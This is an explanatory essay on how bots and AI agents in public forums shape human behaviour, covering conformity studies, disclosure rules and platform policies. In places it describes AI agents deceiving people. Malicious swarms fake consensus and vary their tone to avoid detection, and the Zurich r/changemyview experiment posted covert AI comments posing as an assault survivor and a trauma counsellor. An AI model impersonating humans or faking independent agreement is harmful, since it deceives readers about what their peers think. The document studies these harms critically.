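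*Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* also reports an online experiment with 348 active Weibo users, which confirmed the effect. The paper attributes the effect both to the quality of the comments and to people being attracted by the fact that a bot had written them. Much of the extra discussion under the posts was among humans rather than with the bot. The people who wrote the posts did not post more overall, but they did post more about the bot.

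The researchers counted comments and likes, which are not norms, and did not test whether the people who joined in wrote as the bot did, or more or less politely than before. People may have joined in partly for the comedy. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) describes sex jokes and dark humour among the bot's replies. When one user wrote that they would be lying in their grave by the time anyone saw the post, the bot answered "Good good good". Weibo admitted that the bot might produce offensive comments. Still, the bot's relevant comments attracted more engagement than its irrelevant ones, which suggests people were not only laughing at its mistakes.

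### Replies and moderators on Reddit

Ma and Lalor (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Human-Bot Interaction on Reddit*, studied one bot and found that the more positive its comment was, the more positive the human reply tended to be. People also reused the bot's words, much as they reuse one another's in conversation. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, notes that people do this even when they know a simple script runs the account.

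A reply usually shares a topic and mood with the comment it answers, so this resemblance does not establish that people copied an account they knew was a bot. Someone who thanks a bot for a cheerful remark will sound cheerful and mention the same subject. People also choose which of a bot's comments to answer, and those who enjoyed a joke are the most likely to reply to it. The finding covers only replies to the bot, so it cannot show that people wrote differently in their next conversation with a human.

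A much larger study, *The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* by Safadi, Lalor and Berente, examined how bots change the pattern of conversation among humans. The journal version, published in 2024, covers almost 70 million Reddit posts. The study distinguishes reflexive bots, which post content when something triggers them, from supervisory bots, which enforce a forum's rules, for instance by deleting posts that break them. One reflexive bot replied to any post that linked to Wikipedia with a summary of the page.

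As reflexive bots became more active, people replied to a wider range of others but had fewer back-and-forth exchanges with the same person. *More chatter and less connection*, the Terry College of Business' account of the work, describes this as a loss of connection. An earlier conference version of the paper found that reflexive bots increased the depth of discussion, which seems to conflict with this. Both could be true if depth refers to long chains of replies, since a chain can grow as strangers each add one comment.

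Forums with more supervisory bots depended less on a few central people. Where there were few such bots, leading members worked with one another and with the wider community to establish and enforce norms, which they had less need to do when enforcement was automated. A bot can therefore affect how newcomers learn a forum's norms without anyone imitating it, because it takes over work that newcomers used to see experienced members do. The researchers mapped who replied to whom but did not measure whether newcomers understood the norms any better or worse.

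Bots go where people are already active, so Safadi and his colleagues followed forums over time and estimated how changes in bot activity preceded changes in the conversation, taking account of each forum's earlier behavior. This controls for lasting differences between forums, such as some always being busier, but it controls less well for growth. A forum that suddenly becomes popular attracts both bots and strangers, and strangers seldom have long exchanges. The data also end in 2019, when Reddit's bots followed fixed rules.

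*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) compared machine-written and human comments on Reddit and found that the machine-written ones were longer, more repetitive and usually harder to read. They also expressed more support and gave others more recognition, while human comments contained more facts, fun, conflict and personal experience. An AI account in an ordinary thread is thus more likely to model reassurance than rudeness, at least without instructions to do otherwise. The study did not measure how human readers responded.

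### Climate protesters who answered bots

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, studied 201,010 tweets about the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion from three weeks in late 2019. They identified 303 people who had replied to or commented on a bot's tweet, and matched them with 184 people who took part in the same discussion but had not answered a bot. For each person, they compared the 30 days before the encounter with the 30 days after it. The estimated effect was

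(exposed after − exposed before) − (matched after − matched before)

The researchers scored each tweet's mood from −1 to 1 with a program that relies mainly on word choice. After people answered a bot, their tweets became more negative than those of the matched users. This shift appeared among supporters of the protests and neutral users, but not among opponents. People tweeted more after meeting bots designed to imitate a grassroots campaign and less after meeting other kinds. Their support for the protests hardly changed. Of those who had answered bots, 7% switched sides, compared with 6% of the others.

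Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any lasting difference between them, and the effect of any news that affected both equally. It does not remove the effect of something that happened only to the exposed group around the day they answered the bot. For example, a user might read that police have cleared a protest, get furious, snap at the first account that mocks the protesters, and stay angry for a fortnight. Her counterpart, matched on traits such as number of followers and tweets, may not have been angry at all. Before the encounters, the difference between the two groups' trends in mood was not statistically significant, though it came close (p = 0.076). The result held up when the researchers used other ways of matching and accounted for people's location and the news they shared.

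Some of the accounts counted as bots may also have belonged to people. The researchers classed nearly half of the accounts as bots, even though they required two detection methods to agree, and they acknowledge that such methods make mistakes. If they misclassified some people, part of the effect came from quarrels between humans. Negative tweets also aren't necessarily rude, since a gloomy tweet about floods scores as negative. The study supports the claim that people sounded more negative after answering accounts that looked automated, but not that they learned how to behave from those accounts.

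The same project also used four bursts of tweets to test whether the mood of one group predicted the mood of the other about half an hour later. The preprint, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Vedres, 2024), and the published paper reported opposite results, which shows how easily findings from this kind of data can change.

| Version | Bursts in which bots' mood predicted people's | Bursts in which people's mood predicted bots' |
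|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Published paper | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Between the two versions, the researchers replaced a standard forecasting test with a model better suited to series that drift together over time, and accounted for how often people shared major news reports. In the published version, which is the better one, the number of bot tweets still predicted the number of human tweets in three bursts, but the mood of the bots' tweets mostly followed that of people's tweets.

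### Ten years of tweets about modified food

In her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Effects of Social Media Bots on Online Discussions* (2025), Ruth Jin-Hee Heo tested whether people take on the language of bots over a much longer period. She collected tweets about genetically modified food from 2009 to 2019 and selected 2,400 accounts, which had written about 1.4 million of the tweets. She used GPT-4 to classify 1,742 of the accounts as bots and 448 as humans. Many of the bots advertised snacks without genetically modified ingredients, while the humans argued about labelling laws and salmon.

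Other programs scored each tweet for emotions such as anger and disgust, for political bias, and for how often it mentioned parties and politicians. Heo averaged the scores by month and ran Granger tests, which check whether one group's past scores help predict another group's current scores beyond what the second group's own past scores predict.

| Feature of the tweets | Did bots predict humans a month later? | Did humans predict bots a month later? |
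|---|---|---|
| References to party politics | Yes (p = 0.03) | No |
| Political bias | No | No |
| Anger | No | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Disgust | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.01) |
| Fear | No | No |

Of the ten tests, only the one linking the bots' disgust to the humans' would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Even that link is strange. The average tweet from either group scored about 0.01 for disgust on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little to pass on. A rise in the bots' average also predicted a rise about 1.7 times as large in the humans' average, which would be surprising if people were copying something they saw only now and then. The humans in the sample wrote fewer than 1,000 tweets a month on average, so one or two disgusted people could have shifted the group's score.

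Heo's method establishes the order of events but does not account for heated discussion. When regulators approved modified salmon, bot owners and other users both had a reason to react, and if the bot owners reacted first, their bots would seem to lead. Heo says these patterns are not enough to claim that bots caused anything, so she added two experiments, one with simulated respondents and one with real people. The experiments examined attitudes to modified food and whether a message seemed to come from a bot, not how people behave in a discussion.

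The influence of bots is also hard to isolate in software projects, where discussion is calmer. *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (2026) examined 1,511 discussions in ten open-source projects. Human comments after the last bot comment had a different emotional profile from those before the first, which the paper treats as strong evidence that the bots had changed the discussion. But bots typically report on a test or close a finished task, and people sound different once a problem has a solution. Comparing earlier and later comments in the same discussion therefore cannot separate the bots' influence from the normal course of the work.

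### When the agents copy the people

The climate study's published result suggests influence in the other direction, from people to bots. Rule-based bots can follow the human mood only crudely, for instance by resharing angry posts, but an AI agent can take on the tone of the thread it reads. If several members sneer about the high street and the agents begin to sneer too, the newcomer sees more sneering than the humans alone would have produced. She may then do the same, and her reply may influence the agents.

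In Chen and colleagues' description game, agents adapted to people when there were few agents, and people adapted to agents when there were many. On live platforms, researchers have mostly studied how agents react to what they read, rather than how people react to agents.

Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, studied Chirper.ai, a social network where only AI agents post. People create an agent by describing its character and interests, and it then posts, comments and follows others by itself. The researchers collected 10.4 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents and kept those in English. They used a program to score each text for toxicity and classed the highest-scoring tenth as toxic.

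The more posts an agent replied to, the more likely it was to have written at least one toxic comment, and this probability rose faster when the posts were toxic. Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure makes agents more toxic. But part of the increase would occur even if agents learned nothing, because the study measured a cumulative probability, which rises with every reply. An agent that wrote a toxic comment one time in ten, regardless of what it read, would have a 65% chance of having written at least one after ten replies and a 99% chance after fifty. Very active agents also answer more toxic posts and write more toxic comments, so it's no surprise that the number of toxic posts an agent had answered predicted with 87% accuracy whether it had ever written a toxic comment.

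The gap between agents that answered toxic posts and agents that answered other posts is better evidence. However, the researchers could see only which posts an agent had answered, not which it had read, so agents with a hostile character may have chosen hostile posts. About 68% of the descriptions people had written for agents that produced toxic comments did not ask for toxic content. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a description can make an agent combative without asking for abuse. Also, more than four-fifths of the content came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and one open model.

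People don't post on Chirper.ai, and the audit didn't measure any outcomes for people. Posts on Moltbook, another forum for AI agents, can likewise show how agents treat one another, but not what human readers learn from them.

### How easily language models follow others

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of agents choosing what they read. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 language models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. They varied what each model read about those participants and counted how often it abandoned the answer it had given alone.

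| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own group, in an arbitrary split into blue and green | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

The models followed other AI assistants reliably more often than unlabelled participants. They followed humans slightly less often than unlabelled participants, but that difference could be chance. If agents in a forum behave the same way, they will pick up one another's habits faster than human members' habits. When the models were told to reason step by step first, the rate at which they followed unlabelled participants fell to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups disappeared. An agent that reasons before it posts may be harder to sway. In research on people, a single participant who gives the right answer greatly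 reduces conformity, but a dissenter from the majority's own group made no difference to the models.

Unlike those questions, customs have no right answers. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt told each model which fruit it preferred and that others preferred the alternative. Four of the six switched to the others' choice more often when their vote would appear under their name than when it was secret. Five did so when the prompt also said that the vote would affect how others evaluated them. Neither change gave the models more information about the fruit, so the difference resembles normative conformity.

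A model that gives way may want approval, or it may simply be continuing a pattern in its training text, where people with an audience tend to give way. The distinction hardly matters for a forum, because an agent that reads a hostile thread under its own account name, among regulars it will meet again, is in the kind of situation that made these models give way.

Other studies also find that the pull is strong but varies between models. Aiello (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found that models often dropped their first judgement after reading one dissenting model's answer and explanation. How far they moved depended more on which model read the answer than on which one wrote it, and small models could persuade much larger ones. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, studied groups of agents choosing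 between two options. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that following the majority lets very large groups of agents coordinate, but can also lead them to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

### Models and people given the same choices

A November 2026 paper in *npj Complexity*, whose authors include Mingmin Feng and Eric Hitz, compared language models directly with humans. A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), gives the main results. The researchers took two earlier surveys, in which 277 people had chosen between energy policies and 284 had decided whether to switch messaging apps. The options differed in several ways, including how many other people had already chosen them. The researchers then gave five language models the respondents' personal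 details and politics and had them make the same choices.

The models generally needed to see fewer people choose an option before choosing it themselves. The researchers then simulated how a choice would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing more and more of the people with AI agents. Across 155,520 runs, choices spread further as the share of agents grew, and even a fairly small share increased the spread.

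This seems to conflict with the line-judgement experiments. Soffer and colleagues' models adopted an unlabelled majority's wrong answer 13% of the time, compared with 32% for people in the 1990 experiment on which the study was based. The likely reason is that the questions differ. A model that knows the answer to a factual question can rely on that knowledge, while the right choice of messaging app depends only on what suits you and your friends. Forum norms are more like the choice of app.

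The simulation includes no data on how people react to agents. The survey respondents read about the choices of other humans, so their answers cannot show whether they would have given less weight to a machine's choice. The researchers used these surveys to estimate the rules by which the simulated teenagers influence one another. The result therefore shows that agents could speed up the spread of a habit if people responded to them as they do to other people, and that assumption is in dispute.

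### What copying does to the worked example

In the earlier worked example, a thread had 14 comments by humans and six by bots, and four of the bots' comments were uncivil however the humans behaved. The result changes if the agents copy the thread. Suppose that agents, like humans, start from their own rate of incivility and move part of the way towards the share of uncivil comments in the whole thread. The figures are again invented, and humans still start at 14%, move halfway and give the agents' comments full weight.

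| How far agents move towards the thread | Stable human rate if agents start out always civil | Stable human rate if agents start out uncivil four times in six |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11% | 26% |
| Halfway | 12% | 22% |
| All the way | 14% | 14% |

When agents copy the people around them, rude agents do less harm, but courteous agents also do less good. If agents copy completely, the humans behave as if the agents were absent. In this simple version, mutual copying does not make a thread spiral out of control, because everyone settles somewhere between their own habits and what they see. A spiral would require agents that overshoot, for instance by answering mild sarcasm with something harsher.

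Agents could also do lasting harm by being slow to change back. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that once a group of agents had agreed on a claim, removing the agreement was far harder than establishing it. Suppose bad news about the high street temporarily raises the humans' own rate of incivility from 14% to 24%, and the agents copy it completely. If both then calm down, the thread returns to 14%. If the humans calm down but the agents stay at 24%, the human rate settles at about 16%, two points higher than before the news. But Banerjee and Moghaddas studied agents that influenced only one another. On a forum, most of the participants may be people, who calm down, and nobody has measured whether agents surrounded by them would stay uncivil.

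## What the evidence means for putting agents into public forums

The owner of the town's forum can't wait for a trial with 12,000 readers in each group, because the five agents are already replying. The owner has to decide how many to run, whether to label them, how they should behave and what job to give them. The evidence is much better for some of these choices than for others.

### How many agents

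The safest approach is to run few agents and have each post rarely. Song's participants moved towards the agents' view when three agents presented a set of arguments, but not when one agent presented them all. In Chen's description game, agents adapted to the people around them when there were only a few agents, but set the group's norms when they made up three-quarters of it. Both experiments were too small to establish a safe number of agents.

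The worked example gives another reason to limit the number of bot comments. In it, halving the number has exactly the same effect as a label that halves the weight readers give the comments, but the owner controls the number directly and can't be sure a label will work. Small cuts achieve little, however. Six bot comments, two-thirds of them uncivil, raised the human rate of incivility from 14% to 26%. Five would still raise it to 25%, three to 22%, and one to about 18%.

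Any limit on agents should apply to comments rather than accounts, since a few busy accounts can fill a thread. Position also matters, because Berry and Taylor's huge Facebook trial showed that the top comments in a thread affect what people write below them. That evidence is much firmer than any from experiments with agents, although people presumably wrote nearly all of the comments in the trial. Keeping agents' comments out of the top positions is an easy precaution.

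### Many accounts with one operator

The number of accounts matters most when readers can't tell that they belong together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that an operator could use such accounts to fake a consensus. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older botnets gave themselves away by copying and pasting messages. A swarm could join several communities, write in the slang of each, give its own posts likes, and keep whatever wording worked best. Readers would see what looked like many independent people agreeing, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that people are swayed more by what their peers seem to think than by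 evidence.

They add that a crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently. Suppose 14 people estimate how much trade the high street would lose without cars, and their errors are equally large on average and unrelated. The variance of their average, a measure of how far it tends to miss, is then 1/14, or 0.07, of one person's. Now suppose that five of the 14 are agents built on the same model, each as accurate as a person but all making the same error. The variance becomes

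(9 + 5²) / 14² ≈ 0.17

of one person's, which is about what six independent people would achieve. The nine residents alone would do better, at 1/9, or 0.11. The five agents make the estimate worse and also make it look better supported.

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms of swarms as possibilities that depend on how platforms work. The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, run from Russia, is a reason for caution about these harms, since 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour limited that campaign and that AI removes the limit. The experiments with labelled agents support part of their argument, since several agents influenced people more than a single agent did. But obvious repetition made some of Lee and Lee's participants resist, and a swarm varies its tone to avoid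 that reaction.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, distinguishes full swarms from coordinated synthetic personas. These personas are accounts with different identities that spread the same message and that people still largely direct. The forum's five agents would come close to that description if the owner presented them as residents. Even though the owner means no harm, a newcomer would see five residents who seemed to agree independently on how to argue. Anyone who runs several agents in one space should therefore tell readers that the agents have one operator. This advice is inferred rather than tested, because none of the experiments told readers that several agents shared an operator.

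### Whether to label them

Readers are poor at spotting bots without help, and those who ignore accounts they guess are bots will ignore almost as many people as bots. Labels may also protect people from social pressure, since the line test and Venerina's dilemmas both suggest that people feel much less pressure from bots when they know they are bots.

In other experiments, AI labels did little to reduce bots' influence. ArgumentBot had about the same effect with an AI label as without one. In Harrell and Traeger's games, a bot's conduct still affected how people treated their next human partner when the bot was labeled, and the label made people less cooperative with that partner.

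These results conflict less than they seem to, because a label mainly weakens people's wish for an agent's approval. The owner should label the agents, mainly because readers are entitled to know what they are, but should not expect the label to make a sneering agent harmless.

Many operators will prefer not to label their agents. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) cites research finding that labels disclosing AI-generated content reduced engagement on TikTok, while its own analysis links AI-assisted writing with more engagement. If both results hold generally, people can increase engagement by using AI but lose some of it by disclosing that use. Voluntary labelling will therefore be patchy, and unlabelled bots may be more easily mistaken for people.

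The placement and wording of a label probably matter too. ArgumentBot's label was part of its name, so it appeared beside every message. A newcomer who reads a thread without opening anyone's profile will miss a label that appears only on the profile. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reports that Instagram changed its "AI creator" label to "AI-generated profile" because the old wording could suggest a human who uses AI tools.

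### The r/changemyview experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the best-known covert trial of AI agents in a forum, to test whether AI could change people's minds. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reports that the researchers posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025 without disclosing it, though they reviewed the comments first. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes bots posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to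 Black Lives Matter.

The moderators learned of the trial only when the researchers notified them, which Ho (2025) reports was a disclosure step in the study. In late April 2025, the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment and called it unauthorised. They did not object to research in general. 404 Media quotes them as saying they had helped more than a dozen teams, and they called an OpenAI experiment acceptable because it had used an offline archive of the forum.

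The university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had worked. The report also quotes Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, who called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

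Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, agreed that the experiment was unethical and that the researchers had failed the people they may have manipulated. (Matias is the researcher who ran the r/science trial with that forum's moderators.)

Consent matters particularly where people are learning what others think and do. Members who believed the invented survivor got false evidence about what survivors believe. They had no reason to discount it, and they could not leave a study they did not know about. People also describe painful experiences in such forums because they think others there are doing the same. After the disclosure, a real survivor who posts faces readers who wonder whether she is a bot.

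Researchers have a reason to work covertly, since people behave differently when they know that machines are present. But they can keep much of the benefit of secrecy without deceiving anyone about the study. Participants in Proma's study knew that they might meet a bot but not which account it was. A forum could announce a trial on the same terms for a fixed period and let members opt out. The announcement would make everybody more suspicious, which would probably shrink the effects and would certainly complicate them. Researchers should accept that drawback rather than deceive members to avoid it.

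### Whose idea of good manners

On this evidence, an owner has more reason to prevent an agent's bad conduct than to expect much from its good conduct. In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, the harm from an uncooperative bot outlasted the benefit of one that returned cooperation. The two Reddit trials of bots that discourage abuse produced one doubtful success and one null result.

An agent should stay courteous however hostile the thread becomes, because language models tend to pick up the tone of what they read. It should adapt in other matters, such as vocabulary and style of argument. Chen's most stubborn agents gained the most influence over their group's ideas, so an agent that never adapts may set the norm for everyone. The evidence for staying courteous is fairly good, but the evidence for adapting comes from a single game about tangrams.

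Somebody still has to choose the standard. The forum's owner thinks people should restate the other side's view before disagreeing with it. A shopkeeper who expects the closure to ruin her may find that hard to do politely, and the town can learn something from her anger. Other regulars may enjoy teasing one another. If five agents always restate their opponents' views, they can make her look unreasonable even though nobody agreed to the rule. Schroeder and colleagues fear that agents that stay in a community for a long time could gradually change its language, symbols and identity. The mechanism would be the same if the owner meant well.

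They also doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and fear over civil messages, and honest operators cannot impersonate people or exploit their biases. But they see a place for openly disclosed tools that help people who lack the time or language skills to take part.

The strongest reply is that a forum without agents isn't neutral either. A few loud members and a ranking system already determine much of what newcomers see, and nobody voted for either. That is a good reason to let agents support a norm the members have chosen, but not to let the owner use agents to impose one. Members or their moderators could write the rule, publish it and change it when they disagree. They may not need agents to spread it, since there is better evidence for the notice of rules on r/science than for any civility bot.

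### Commenter, summariser or moderator

An agent that comments like an ordinary member misleads readers most about what members do. Giving the agent a narrower job avoids some of this problem, and since 2025 researchers have tested agents that summarise the discussion.

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*) ran two preregistered experiments in simulated, interactive social media feeds. People who saw AI-generated summaries wrote better comments but engaged less with the threads. Toxicity and negative emotion did not rise systematically. Comments also became more similar in meaning to the summaries, which the researchers describe as anchors for the discussion.

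The improvement among people who saw summaries is harder to interpret because their comments also became more like the summaries, whereas most of the Facebook users in Berry and Taylor's trial improved without borrowing wording. If a good comment is partly one that covers the same points as a summary, some of the gain may be repetition. The loss of engagement may matter little in a forum that answers technical questions, where people can read a summary and leave, but it matters more in a town forum, which exists partly so that neighbours talk to one another.

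The form of the summary affects opinions as well. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussion threads. People moved further towards the majority when the display included the percentage of commenters who agreed than when they read the comments alone. Written summaries of the arguments made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less. A percentage gives readers a descriptive norm for opinion, so it should at least be accurate.

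Agents in a thread can distort a summary of it. If five agents and four of nine residents favour closing the high street, a summary of all 14 replies would show 64% support, although only 44% of the residents agree. Even if the agents' comments were labelled, the total would not show this. A summariser should leave automated accounts out of its counts, and should give the real proportions in a polarised thread instead of one paragraph for each side.

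Tools that help people write have roughly the opposite effect. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested several of them with 680 people, including one that gave feedback on draft comments and one that suggested how to start a conversation. Some of the tools raised engagement, but people thought the discussion was less authentic and of lower quality. The comments appear under a person's own name, so labeling accounts would not reveal the AI's part.

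The remaining role is moderator. People gave more arguments when ArgumentBot had a moderator's rank, which suggests that they pay more attention to an agent with authority. That makes the choice of rules more important. Because quietly hiding comments seems to teach their writers nothing, a moderating agent should tell people what it removed and under which rule, and name a human they can appeal to. It should also leave some moderation to regular members, so that newcomers still see them explain the rules.

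For most forums, a labelled summariser or moderator is probably a better choice than an agent that joins the discussion, because readers are less likely to mistake either for a human member. However, the evidence for better comments comes from simulated feeds, where nobody was arguing with people they would meet in daily life.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some of this disclosure since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the Article 50 duties almost unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The exception is that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the invisible, machine-readable marks that AI-generated content must carry, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines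 on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

Article 50 requires providers, the organisations that build AI systems or put them into service under their own name, to design those systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include bots on social networks among these systems and call for agents to disclose on whose behalf they act. People must receive the notice by the first interaction at the latest. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". Providers may skip the notice when the interaction is obviously with an AI, meaning there is "almost no doubt left". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

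The duty may not cover forum readers who learn norms by watching an agent reply to others. It protects people who interact with an agent, and the guidelines exclude people who merely see AI output that someone else passes on. These readers seem to fall between the two groups. A separate duty covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A forum reply about a high street may not count as such text. Platforms that only host content have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. The article also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so it might still permit a covert academic trial, but research ethics and data protection law would apply.

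California's law is much narrower. Since July 2019 it has forbidden people to use an undisclosed bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), it exempts the service providers of online platforms. A bot that poses as a resident to teach manners, or to argue about a council's plans for a street, would usually fall outside the law. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required bots to disclose themselves when they first communicate with someone and to answer truthfully when asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation, but it stalled in committee in August 2025. The 2026 laws covered in Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) include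 rules for customer-service chatbots and companion chatbots used by children, but none about bots in forums.

In March 2026, Reddit announced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways and said it would keep removing spam bots (PPC Land, 2026). According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit will only in rare cases ask accounts to prove that a human runs them, when they show signs of automation. A covert agent that behaves enough like a person may therefore never face the check.

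X is stricter. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require written approval before anyone runs an AI reply bot, and allow automated replies only to people who have invited them, with one reply per invitation. The account must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator and link to an account that a human manages. Even approved bots may not impersonate humans. These rules would prohibit a bot that rebukes strangers, even politely. People can still paste AI-written replies by hand, because X's technical block applies only to automated replies, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

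Meta's rules concentrate on deception. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy bans networks of inauthentic accounts that the same people control and use to deceive Meta or its users. Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label applies to accounts whose apparent owner is an AI-generated person, not to people who merely use AI tools. Accounts that need the label but don't carry it lose recommendations. A text agent with no invented face could escape the Instagram rule, and the ban on networks would not cover an agent working alone. Meta has also had trouble applying its existing labels. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was concerned by reports that only part of the output from Meta's own AI tools was properly labelled.

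The table applies each set of rules to the five agents in the high street thread.

| Rules | Would the agents have to disclose that they are bots? | Would the rules limit how many there are? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, to the people they interact with | No |
| California's bot law | Only if they misled people to sell something or sway an election | No |
| Reddit | Yes, through the [App] label | No |
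| X | Yes, and they would need approval and an invitation to reply | Only by barring one operator's duplicate accounts |
| Meta | On Instagram, if their profiles showed AI-generated people | Only by banning deceptive networks |

None of these rules addresses the share of a discussion that comes from machines. X's ban on duplicate accounts would probably stop one owner from running five agents with the same job, but it would not stop five owners from running one each. If 50 operators each placed one courteous, labelled agent in a thread with 20 residents, every operator might comply and the agents would still write most of what a newcomer reads. A platform could at least show the proportion at the top of each thread, for example that five of 14 replies came from automated accounts. Platforms have no good basis yet for choosing a maximum share, because the influence of Chen's agents depended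 on the model as well as on their share.
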